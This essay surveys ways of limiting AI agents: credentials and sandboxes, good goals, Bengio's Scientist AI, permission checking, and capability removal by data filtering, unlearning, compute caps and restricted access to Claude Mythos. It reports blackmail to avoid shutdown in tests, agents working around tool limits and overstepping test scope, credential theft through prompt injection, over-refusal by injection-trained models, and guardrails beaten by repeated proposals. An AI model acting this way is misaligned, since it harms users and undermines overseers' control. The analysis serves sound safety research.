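Scott Alexander, whose review of Drexler was fairly sympathetic, makes a different objection to the theory in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He agrees that access controls are valuable while AI is near the human level, because they buy time, but he thinks they would fail against a far more capable opponent. He borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divided security threats into Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, and everyone else, on the grounds that a good password will stop anyone except Mossad.

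Alexander argues that ordinary computer security assumes that some parts of the system are definitely friendly and that attackers have limited means. Intelligence agencies can't assume either, so however good the CIA's access controls are, it still has to look for Russian spies among its employees. Alexander would apply the same reasoning to a superintelligent AI and make sure it doesn't want to attack.

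This is a good objection to relying on access controls forever, but the joke doesn't quite prove it. Mossad is frightening because it has drones, agents and a state budget as well as clever people. The same people with no money or equipment couldn't replace anybody's phone. The example counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument only if a sufficiently clever system could acquire Mossad's resources starting from almost nothing.

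*AI is not normal technology*, a reply from May 2026, argues that intelligence is necessary for power but not sufficient. Powerful people who aren't brilliant themselves hire physicists, and an AI could hire people and other AIs in the same way. The reply is partly an answer to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who points out in *The mistake of conflating intelligence* that anyone who defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals has defined power, and would have to call Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

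Hiring requires money or something else to offer, so the argument again depends on how easily a competent system can get resources. RepliBench measures a small part of that. Persuasion also matters, because a system with no credentials can still try to persuade people to give it theirs. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology* responds with a 2025 study in which GPT-4, adapting its arguments to its opponent, out-argued humans in most one-on-one debates. But handing over a password might get someone fired, a risk people don't face when they change their minds in a debate. The prediction is still unresolved, and the maintainer who refused the malicious code is only one case in its favor.

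### Is a missing credential a missing action?

The answer depends on what counts as an action. In the furniture shop, the result of a command can be written as

outcome = T(a, e)

where a is the command the agent sends and e is the state of everything around it, including the credentials it holds. T stands for the way the world responds. If an action is a command, then taking away the administrator's password leaves the action space as it was and changes only e. The agent can still type the command that erases the orders, but it gets an error. If an action is an effect, such as erasing the orders, the agent has lost an action.

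Both descriptions are correct, and for a ready-made tool they are equivalent. Suppose the shop gives its agent a "refund customer" button with the necessary password built in. Removing the button and canceling the password would have the same effect on customers.

In practice, these limits differ mainly in what the agent would have to do to undo them. It has to alter the program that passes on its commands to recover a missing function, and it needs a flaw in the sandbox or help from someone outside to recover a network connection. It needs only a copy of a short string of characters to recover a credential. A missing credential is therefore the weakest of these limits if the agent can find a copy, and close to the strongest if it can't.

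Operators can also let an agent use a credential without showing it to the agent. The shop could keep the database password in a separate program that accepts only one request, for the number of late orders, and adds the password itself. The agent then can't copy the password or use it for anything else. Claude Cowork uses a milder version of this, giving its virtual machine a weaker token for each session instead of the user's credentials. A thief who copied the token would get less access, and for less time, and the token can be canceled without affecting the user's own access.

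The two views largely agree on limiting credentials, because a password with narrow permissions restricts both the agent's resources and its interface. Both sides would give the shop's agent read-only access. Neither should be reassured that an agent has only one tool if that tool holds the administrator's password.

They still disagree about whether narrow permissions will stay narrow as agents get better at searching. AISI tested this on its own research systems. The test assumed an attacker with an ordinary researcher's access, and an AI agent tried to cross permission boundaries, reach other researchers' data or extract credentials. The agent worked in a staging environment with no real data, but AISI says the findings applied equally to the live system.

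Defenders can reply that tests like this let operators close the gaps before a hostile agent finds them, but sceptics can answer that the next model will find gaps this one missed. Repeating the test on the same system with each new model, after every round of repairs, would help show who is right. The defenders would have the better case if new models soon stopped finding new routes. If each model found more, a list of an agent's credentials would be a poor guide to what it could reach.

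## Whether good goals make limits unnecessary

An agent looks for ways past its permissions only if it has a reason to. Besides limiting a system's actions or competence, developers can therefore try to give it goals that people would be happy for it to pursue. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) sets the demanding standard that an AI's motivations should stop it from going rogue even when it has a real chance of succeeding. Carlsmith treats controlling an AI's options as a separate task and doesn't claim that good motivations make such control unnecessary.

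Someone who did claim that could argue as follows:

1. A system does harm only by choosing a harmful action.
2. A system with good goals doesn't choose actions that it expects to be harmful.
3. A system with good goals therefore does no harm, however able it is and whatever it has access to.

A system with excellent goals can expect its actions to do good and still do harm, because it may be wrong about its situation or about what people want. Good goals alone therefore don't show that limits are unnecessary. Relying on them is attractive because good goals should become more valuable as competence grows, whereas a barrier usually becomes less reliable.

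### Deceived, mistaken or too determined

Deception shows most clearly why a system with good goals still needs limits. In Anthropic's exercise, an attacker disguised a theft as routine work, and Claude sent off the employee's credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Better intentions wouldn't have prevented this, because helping an employee with routine work is already a good intention.

A well-meaning agent could try to be more suspicious, but it would then turn away more honest requests. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack, and the agent recognizes 99% of attacks but also wrongly suspects 2% of honest requests. Out of 100,000 requests, it stops 99 attacks, lets one through and turns away 1,998 honest requests. To reduce both kinds of error, it needs to become more competent at judging evidence, so limiting its competence would make it easier to fool.

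False beliefs can come from mistakes as well as from attackers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet.

An agent can also misread its task. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to "fill in the tax form so I can see how it looks", and the assistant, trying to help, also files it with the tax office. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports an error with the same result, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a live website. An agent that cares about getting things right might ask first, but only if it notices that the instruction is ambiguous.

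Third, the agent may understand its task and pursue it past limits that nobody thought to write down. The same Anthropic report describes Claude working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web-fetching tool. These cases had minimal effects, but in a more serious case, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of its 43 runs in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

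A defender of good goals can fairly reply that a system with good goals wouldn't overstep. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) supports this reply. It blames the hacking incidents partly on a failure of operational security, but also on two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Unlike deception and misreading, then, overstepping doesn't refute the argument, but it does raise the practical question of whether developers can train goals that hold up in situations they didn't foresee.

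### How far trained goals carry over

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's work on a failure in its models. In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute Claude's behavior largely to its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools and so hadn't taught the model how to behave as an agent.

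Researchers applied different kinds of extra training to Claude Sonnet 4, then measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| What the training examples showed | Tokens of training text | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| The model declines a similar temptation | About 30 million | 15% |
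| The model declines and reasons about its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| The model advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on chats in which the model only gave advice to a user facing a temptation carried over to how the model acted in the tests, where it faced the temptation itself and had tools to act on it. This training needed far less text than training on imitations of the tests.

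The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, the rate of misbehavior rose to 19%, which erased most of the benefit.

Training directly on imitations of the test reduced misbehavior on the test but not in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model with the improved training. Judged by the blackmail test alone, the two models would have seemed about equally safe.

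Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended behavior before the final stage of alignment training. Models that went through an identical final stage could end up with different values, depending on which documents were used earlier. The same examples of good behavior are therefore compatible with more than one set of goals, so a developer can't infer a model's goals from the examples alone.

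OpenAI had less success training models on documents about AI behavior. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares the effects of documents about well-behaved AIs and documents about badly behaved ones. The choice of documents made no substantial difference on realistic chat and agent tests. Documents about badly behaved AIs did worsen behavior in situations close to the ones they described, but this effect tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason through problems. These early results show that a method that works in one laboratory may fail in another, but they don't contradict Anthropic's results, since the models, documents and tests were different.

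Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, also warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey adds that such failures are becoming harder to spot, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. People who read a model's reasoning to check its aims will therefore learn less about them.

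A perfect test score wouldn't show that limits are unnecessary either. Kutasov and colleagues say that Opus 4.5's score of zero on their tests doesn't guarantee safety in every situation. If a model passes 300 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, an agent with 1,000 similar opportunities to misbehave each day would do so about ten times, assuming real situations resemble the tests.

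### Removing goals instead of improving them

Bengio and colleagues propose a more radical answer to the same problem, that nobody yet knows how to set an agent's goals reliably. They would build a very capable system with no goals. Section 3.2 of their paper compares this with weakening either of the other two pillars of agency, intelligence and affordances.

Limiting intelligence means training a system on data about one task, or copying one skill from a general model into a smaller one. Bengio and colleagues think this can make an agent safe enough for jobs such as driving a car, especially if its actions are also confined to that job. But some risk remains, and several narrow systems could still collude. A narrow system also can't help scientists understand the world in general, which is what Bengio and colleagues most want from AI.

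Limiting affordances preserves that ability, but not completely, because even an answer on a screen can influence its reader. Removing goal-directedness lets a system know as much as possible, provided it doesn't prefer one outcome to another. This is the main attraction of their third option, which also narrows the affordances as a second safeguard.

Bengio and colleagues define a preference quite strictly. Suppose 30% of scans with a certain pattern show a tumor. A program trained only to predict accurately will learn to answer 30%. If developers train a second program and count errors on tumors twice, its best answer is about 46% (0.6 divided by 1.3). The developers may have a good reason for this, but by this definition only the second program has a preference.

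Scientist AI separates understanding from acting by dividing the work between two parts. A *world model* produces theories of cause and effect that could explain the data. Each theory gets more weight if it fits the data well and less if it takes many words to state. An *inference machine* then answers questions by averaging over the theories:

P(answer | question) = sum over theories of [weight of theory × P(answer | question, theory)]

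Suppose a doctor asks an AI system how likely a new combination of drugs is to cause harm. The system gives 80% weight to a theory that implies a 1% risk and 20% weight to one that implies a 50% risk. The weighted average is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50%, or 10.8%. If the system relied only on the more likely theory, it would answer 1%, which is dangerously overconfident.

Each question has only one correct answer, given the theories and their weights, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effect on the reader. It would also keep no memory from one question to the next. Like the counterfactual oracle, it could predict events in a world that its answer does not influence.

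In practice, a neural network would only approximate the correct answers, so some of that freedom would remain. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to shrink the system's errors but to make agents trained by today's methods more prone to misalignment. They acknowledge that researchers have tried the methods for generating theories only in particular fields, on theories short enough for a small network to produce. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop the approach.

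Scientist AI could also check each action an agent proposes by estimating the probability of harm and allowing the action only if the estimate is below a threshold. With a threshold of 5%, it would block the drug combination even though the most likely theory is that the drugs are safe. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues would build such a guardrail by further training an existing model. They require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so this safeguard depends on having more competence in the system doing the checking.

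An agent that can keep trying may get past a guardrail that reviews its proposals. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves 1% of harmful proposals, and its mistakes are independent. An agent that submits 100 different harmful proposals then has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. The operator could stop the agent after its first rejection, but that would itself be a limit on the agent's actions.

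A more basic objection, which Tallinn raised against tool AI, is that a predictor becomes an agent once a simple program carries out its answers. Bengio and colleagues concede this. If the program also adds each result to the next question, the growing list of results serves as the memory that Scientist AI was built without. The predictor still has no preferences, but if the surest way to finish a job is to get the administrator's password, an accurate predictor will give that answer.

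Bengio and colleagues propose using another copy of Scientist AI to screen the questions and answers for danger. This could prevent misuse by customers who reach the system through its owner's service, but not by someone who has their own copy and removes the screen. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures won't be enough without laws and international treaties. Even a system with no goals therefore needs limits on who can connect it and what they can connect it to.

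### Permission that the model can't see

A guardrail that predicts harm also needs information about what the user has authorized, because the command to delete a customer's account is the same whether the customer or a thief asked for it.

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that this is why training models to refuse dangerous requests works much better for chatbots than for agents. Harmful text, such as instructions for making a weapon, is harmful whoever asked for it, so a model can learn to recognize it. The harm in an action lies in the relation between the authority it uses and the authority the user granted. They call an action *over-privileged* when

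auth(a) ⊄ A

where auth(a) is the authority that action a uses and A is the authority granted. If a user lets an assistant read the inbox and draft replies, deleting a message falls outside A. Nothing in the words "delete message" reveals this, because A is a fact about the arrangement around the model.

Li and Zhao call an action aligned only if it does what the user intended, stays within A and isn't under an attacker's control. The usual tests check only whether a model refuses attacks and complies with honest requests. If one agent shares only the folder a colleague needs and another shares the user's whole account, both get the same score because both complied with an honest request.

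Their evidence comes from three earlier studies they co-wrote. One examined models trained to reject prompt injections and found that the models had learned the typical wording of attacks. A single word associated with attacks raised the rate of wrongful refusals by up to 50%, and accuracy on harmless tasks fell by up to 40% when the topic was unfamiliar.

Another study tested such models as agents on multi-step tasks. On harmless tasks, they failed at the first step 47–77% of the time, compared with 3% for the same kind of model without the training. When an agent refused a harmless step, the surrounding software retried and got another refusal, so the share of tasks that ran out of time rose from 13% to as much as 99%.

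The training also failed against real attacks. In one, a document the agent retrieved contained a request to delete a user's account as a demonstration for "QA testing" (quality assurance). The original model refused, but the specially trained model complied with such requests 78% of the time because they contained none of the words it had learned to associate with attacks.

In the remaining study, which involved no attackers and no special training, frontier models chose among tools with different levels of access. The strongest model chose wrongly in more than a third of requests, and fewer than 15% of requests stayed within least privilege from start to finish. One reason is that broad tools are often easier to use. A tool that shares one folder needs the folder's name, while a tool that shares everything may need no details. Models also treated a request about several items as permission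 to act across a whole set of resources. They could have stopped to check by declining to choose a tool, but did so in fewer than 1.5% of cases.

Li and Zhao conclude that developers can't train this kind of safety into a model. They argue that a separate program should hold the list of what the user has authorized, check each action against it, and then permit the action, narrow it or ask a person. They also see this as a reason to remove defenses from the model.

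That goes too far, because in their own example the original model refused to delete the account using only the text in front of it, so its judgment was useful. An operator can also write the permissions into the model's instructions, but an attacker can then write a convincing extension of them, and the model has no sure way to tell that it is false. A separate program that ignores the text and checks its own list doesn't have this weakness.

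Somebody still has to write the list of allowed actions, which is easy for "refund order 512" and hard for "sort out my finances". Li and Zhao count open-ended tasks among the unsolved problems. A list broad enough for the agent to do such a task will also allow many harmful actions. The program won't stop those, so the user has to rely on the agent's goals and judgment.

### Which dangers remain

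Good goals help most in a system that would otherwise pursue its own aims, because such a system would use its growing competence to look for gaps in any barrier. They also help prevent misuse, but only when the model can recognize the harm.

Good goals protect against outside attackers and accidents mainly by making an agent more willing to stop and ask. An agent that hasn't noticed a problem won't ask, and in trying to help it will serve the attacker or make the mistake worse. Limits on credentials and network access work better because they cap the damage an agent can do by acting on a false belief, wherever the belief came from.

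Good goals can also make limits more effective. A read-only password will usually be enough for an agent that isn't trying to get around it, and an agent that knows others may deceive it has a good reason to accept the restriction. But if an agent treats a blocked page as a problem to solve, as Claude did when it used link shorteners, the barrier has to be strong enough to stop an attacker.

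## Limiting competence: how it is done and how well it holds

An agent that tries to get past every barrier does little harm if it is bad at getting past them. Developers can therefore try to limit the ability itself. If a model never learned how to make a virus more infectious, a terrorist can't extract the method from its memory with a cleverly worded request.

People use "limiting competence" for four measures that work very differently.

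| Measure | Effect on the model's ability | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Never training the ability | The model doesn't acquire it | Later training, or supplying the missing information |
| Removing it after training | The model loses some or all of it | Often a short spell of further training |
| Blocking its use with safeguards | None | A request that gets past the safeguard |
| Withholding the model | None | Theft, or a decision to release it |

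Only the first two reduce competence in the strict sense, because they change what the model can work out. A safeguard leaves the skill in place and blocks some of the outputs that would use it, so it limits the model's actions. Withholding limits who can use the interface. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is a borderline case because it changes the model, but the skill usually remains, and people can bring it out with the right prompt or a little more training.

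### Filtering the training data

The most direct way to keep a model from learning something is to remove the relevant texts before training begins. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. For safety, they tested a stand-in, knowledge that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They proceeded as follows:

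1. A language model read 24,453 documents on risky biology and listed their key terms, such as "pathogen".
2. A simple program searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two and stayed in.
3. In the strict version of the filter, the program removed all the others. In a milder version, used only for the last stage of training, a small classifier (a model that sorts texts into categories) read them and let the harmless ones back in.
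4. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining text, and one on the unfiltered text for comparison. Each model got the same amount, 550 billion tokens.

In the last stage of training, the keyword list alone removed 9.4% of documents. Adding the classifier cut that to 5%, which kept more harmless text in the training data. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

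Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows. On the standard test of this knowledge, always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On a second version of the test, in which the models rated each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss outside biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

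When a company publishes a model's weights, which are its trained parameters, anyone can download them and train the model further, which could undo its ignorance. Other safeguards for such models usually fail within a few hundred steps of retraining. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about risky biology. They also stayed ignorant after training on ordinary encyclopedia articles, though the same training undid the rival safeguards.

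This is still a modest obstacle in absolute terms. The attack took 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $100 at $3 an hour each. O'Brien and colleagues think the real bottleneck would be good training text, because the set of documents and test questions they used had cost its makers more than $200,000. But an attacker wouldn't need to retrain a filtered model if a comparable unfiltered one could be downloaded.

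### Handing the model what it doesn't know

A filtered model lacks certain facts, but it can still use them if they appear in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers. Each was hard for a non-expert to answer unaided but trivial with the summary. When the prompt included the summary, the filtered models answered well, much like the unfiltered one.

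A search tool could therefore undo much of what the filter achieved. The test was easier than real use, since the prompt contained exactly the right passage, while an agent searching the web would have to find it and perhaps combine it with others. But today's agents routinely do both. An operator who relies on a filtered model's ignorance also has to control what it can look up, so this limit on competence depends on a limit on environment-side resources.

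O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the user could find the information by searching, the model would add little danger. This is a fair point about a user with one question, but it is less convincing for an agent that can read hundreds of papers overnight and work out how they fit together.

They also tried an alternative safeguard called circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that harmful text disrupts its internal processing while harmless text leaves it unchanged. Circuit breaking had nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses to filtering.

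| Attack | Filtering | Circuit breaking | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on risky biology | Resists | Fails quickly | Resists |
| Answer supplied in the prompt | Fails | Resists | Resists |
| Both attacks at once | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The combination is clearly better than either safeguard alone, especially for a company that keeps its weights private, because its customers can put anything in the prompt but can't freely retrain the model. For an attacker who has downloaded the model, the bottom row is the relevant one.

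O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to use this weakness in private models. A company could train a single model without the dangerous knowledge and keep that knowledge in a separate database. All users would get the model, but only vetted scientists would also get the database. The company could then grant or cancel access to the knowledge without further training.

### Filtering word by word

Removing a whole document from the training data because of one unwanted paragraph also discards the useful text around it, but keeping the document leaves that paragraph in. Even small fragments of text can teach a model something. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that OpenAI trained its early model GPT-2 on English documents with occasional bits of French, and people could still get some basic French out of it.

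They therefore filtered individual tokens. Their classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security, and is designed to mark whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". They replaced each marked token with a blank placeholder. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, while keeping biology, the field closest to it.

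The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. When whole documents were filtered instead, the figure was about one 30th. Both effects grew with model size, which is encouraging because the models that worry people are far larger. The filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams. It did slightly worse in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects.

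Removing knowledge from a model can create a new hazard. The filtered models often answered ordinary health questions with fluent nonsense, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. A developer would want such a model to decline instead, and Rathi and Radford found this easier to teach than they had expected. After the same refusal training, the model with medical tokens removed from its training data refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing more of the other questions. But filtered models were poor at distinguishing branches of medicine, such as neurology and infectious disease, so a developer would struggle to make them answer questions about one and refuse the other.

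### Removing a skill afterwards

Filtering has to happen before training, which can take months and be very expensive. It would be far more convenient to train one model on everything and then remove unwanted knowledge. Researchers call this removal *unlearning*. A common method pushes the model's internal representation of the unwanted subject toward random noise while keeping its representation of other subjects steady.

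Unlearning gives good results at first, but *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) notes that a little targeted retraining can often restore the knowledge, much of which may have stayed in the weights. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, unlearning initially reduced medical ability much more than filtering did. Yet the model that had unlearned medicine needed only one-thirteenth as much retraining to recover as the one that had never seen the medical tokens, and this gap widened as the models got bigger. Unlearning seems mostly to cut off access to knowledge that is still there.

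The newest work moves the deletion into the training itself. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical documents and then used some of them in reverse. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens from medical papers it took to bring each model level with an unfiltered one at predicting such papers. These are the results for their largest models, with about a billion parameters:

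| Method | Retraining needed (tokens) | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 times |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million | 20 times |

Suppression's advantage over document filtering grew from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. Suppression barely worsened general text prediction, but it reduced performance on biology somewhat more than document filtering alone did.

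Even after a twentyfold improvement, an attacker could catch up using only one ten-thousandth of the roughly 20 billion tokens the billion-parameter model was trained on. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted attack for far longer, but the two tests measure different things. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about biology, whereas Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted the next word of a medical paper, which depends partly on picking up the style and vocabulary. On medical exam questions, their suppressed model was still behind the filtered one after a much longer attack. The ranking of the methods is therefore more trustworthy than any single figure for how long an attack would take.

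All these methods target knowledge and do much less about behavior. A developer can probably keep a model from knowing much virology, but can't filter out a willingness to deceive. O'Brien and colleagues cite studies in which filtering out toxic text left models no safer, and sometimes easier to manipulate. They suspect that a precise fact comes from a small set of documents, which a filter can find, while a tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge and can arise from almost anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviors.

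### Drexler's almost empty learner

Filtering starts with everything and takes some of it away. Four years before his report on AI services, Drexler proposed going the other way. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, assumed a difficult situation in which AI systems can already build better AI systems, nobody understands how they work inside, and commercial pressure ensures that people will use them anyway. His plan was to use such a system to produce something emptier than itself:

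1. Developers give the powerful system the job of writing the smallest program that can still learn any subject well. ("MDL" stands for minimum description length, a measure of size.)
2. They test each candidate by teaching it various subjects, and keep the smallest one that passes.
3. They teach separate copies a single specialty each, from material that people have checked. Drexler called this "knowledge metering".
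4. After each task, they restore the copy to a saved state.

Size matters here because facts and plans take up space. Suppose one candidate fits its method of learning into 50 megabytes and another needs 51 because it also contains a plan for getting onto the internet. Choosing the smaller candidate gets rid of the plan without anyone having to find or understand it.

As in his later remark about physics and Wikipedia, Drexler relied on a distinction between facts a system can deduce and facts it has to be told, such as most of history and biology. He admitted that it can be extremely hard to judge how much a clever system could infer from bits of everyday knowledge.

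He would then connect the specialists. In his example, one program discusses an engineering problem with the user, another turns the discussion into a formal specification, and others generate designs, test them and store the good ones. The parts that do the engineering never deal with the user and don't need to know any human language. Drexler acknowledged that safe parts can add up to a dangerous whole, and that his techniques can't guarantee safety on their own. He returned to the plan in section 30 of his 2019 report, arguing that developers could use risky AI to help develop safe AI.

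Nobody has built a learner like this. Language models became general by training on text about everything, and that training gave them both their facts and most of their skill at learning new things, so the two are hard to separate. The closest existing work is probably *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026), which has developers specify what a model should keep and makes it forget everything else. This way, developers don't have to list every harmful thing a user might ask for. But the method starts from a model that has already been trained on everything, so it may have the same problem as other unlearning methods if traces of the knowledge remain.

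### Capping the computing power

Unlike the methods so far, a limit on computing power doesn't require developers to decide which abilities are dangerous, because it holds back all abilities together.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) bases the case for such a limit on the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A program that predicts how proteins fold may be superhuman but narrow, and a chatbot may be general but need a person to steer it. Aguirre considers such systems manageable and would let developers make them very powerful, as long as no system has all three properties at a high level. As with Bengio and colleagues' three pillars, removing one element is supposed to be enough. But Aguirre's list includes generality, so two of its three items concern competence, while autonomy is mainly about how much people let a system do unsupervised.

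To enforce this, governments would require developers to report the computing power they use and would set hard caps on how much they could use to train a model and to run it. Developers who still combined the three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, so a victim wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Makers of more limited systems would get legal protection. Aguirre would build part of the enforcement into the chips, much as phones have built-in security features. Only a handful of companies make the specialized chips, so inspectors would have few places to watch.

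A cap on training is easy to state, since there is a common rule of thumb for the number of arithmetic operations involved:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For the models in *Deep Ignorance*, this gives 6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion, or about 2.3 × 10^22. If a government capped training compute at 10^24, for example, developers could use about 44 times as much. A cap on operation limits how many copies of a model can run and how fast. A data center whose cap allowed 1,000 copies at normal speed could instead run 100 copies ten times faster, but not 1,000 at that speed.

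Capping computing power is attractive because officials can count chips, whereas experts still disagree about which skills would let a system escape human control. But computing power is a crude measure of ability. If researchers find a training method that needs half as much computing, developers could build systems under the old cap that used to require twice as much, so governments would have to keep lowering it. Ability also depends heavily on the training data. Rathi and Radford's filtered and unfiltered models used comparable amounts of computing, yet their medical ability differed as much as if one had used thousands of times more. A cap low enough to rule out systems that are expert at hacking would probably also rule out systems that are expert at drug design, while a somewhat higher cap might allow both.

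Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that planning and autonomy lagged behind AI's other abilities. That gap has since narrowed a great deal. By June 2026, Anthropic had reported that its model Mythos 5 did original genomics research for more than a week, largely on its own. Governments that adopted the scheme now would have to restrict systems that companies already sell, as well as prevent future ones.

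### Claude Mythos: limiting access to an able model

The best-known attempt in 2026 to hold back a dangerous AI ability restricted who could use the model and left the ability intact. On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system famous for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic gave access to a group of large technology companies and more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so they could fix the flaws before attackers had similar tools.

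The model's ability to find flaws was a worry, but Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned by its ability to turn flaws into working pieces of an attack and join the pieces together. Epoch AI, a research group that checked the public evidence, agreed that this was a major advance.

Anthropic did not set out to train the model to hack. It attributes the model's hacking ability to strong coding and reasoning skills, on which the model also beat every earlier model. This matters a great deal for the idea of never training a dangerous ability, because there may have been no separate hacking training that Anthropic could have left out to prevent the result.

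The restriction on general use lasted less than three months, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to approved partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Anthropic lifts some of the safeguards for Mythos.

Those safeguards are mainly classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests related to hacking, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flags a request, an older and less able model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. The user therefore gets a less competent system for that request, though Fable's own competence stays the same. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers cautious, so they also flag some harmless requests, but they are triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

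A competitor can use a third group of requests to copy much of a strong model's ability, by asking it a huge number of questions and training a weaker model on the answers. This practice is also called distillation, but it is unrelated to Drexler's. The copy would have none of the original's safeguards, so Anthropic's classifiers look for this pattern too.

These barriers work more as restricted interfaces than as limits on competence. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to prevent every way around them, and aims to make the remaining ones slow and expensive enough to catch. The safeguards also protect only against the public. Partners with fewer restrictions, Anthropic's own staff and outside testers all work with the model's full ability, as in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test.

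Keeping the weights private does let Anthropic withdraw access to a model after release. The publisher of an open model can't do this once thousands of people have downloaded it. Anthropic suspended access to both models for a time and later restored it, according to a notice on its own announcement.

Anthropic kept the arrangement for the next version. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. In October, Anthropic set up three levels of access for security professionals, who apply for the one that suits their work.

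### When the dangerous skill is also the useful one

The main objection to limiting competence is that the same ability is often both dangerous and useful. An engineer could repair the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD only after it was found, and an attacker would have needed the same discovery to exploit it. If a model can't find flaws, neither engineers nor attackers can use it for this purpose.

The experiments in biology and medicine are partly reassuring, because they show that developers can remove a large body of specialized facts from a model and lose only a little of its knowledge of the neighboring subject. Hacking ability looks much harder to remove. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions whether filtering can limit abilities as closely entwined as attacking and defending computer systems, and whether a model could learn something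 dangerous from texts that are each harmless.

Drexler's distinction suggests why the two fields differ. Altering a virus requires facts that were measured in a laboratory, and a filter can remove the papers that report them. Hacking relies far more on logic and on understanding how programs work. Drexler says that even his almost empty learner would have to retain computer science, mathematics and logic. A model searching for a flaw also often has the program's code in front of it, much like the filtered models that received the answer in their prompt. Making a model worse at hacking may therefore require making it worse at programming, and few customers would pay for a model that programs poorly.

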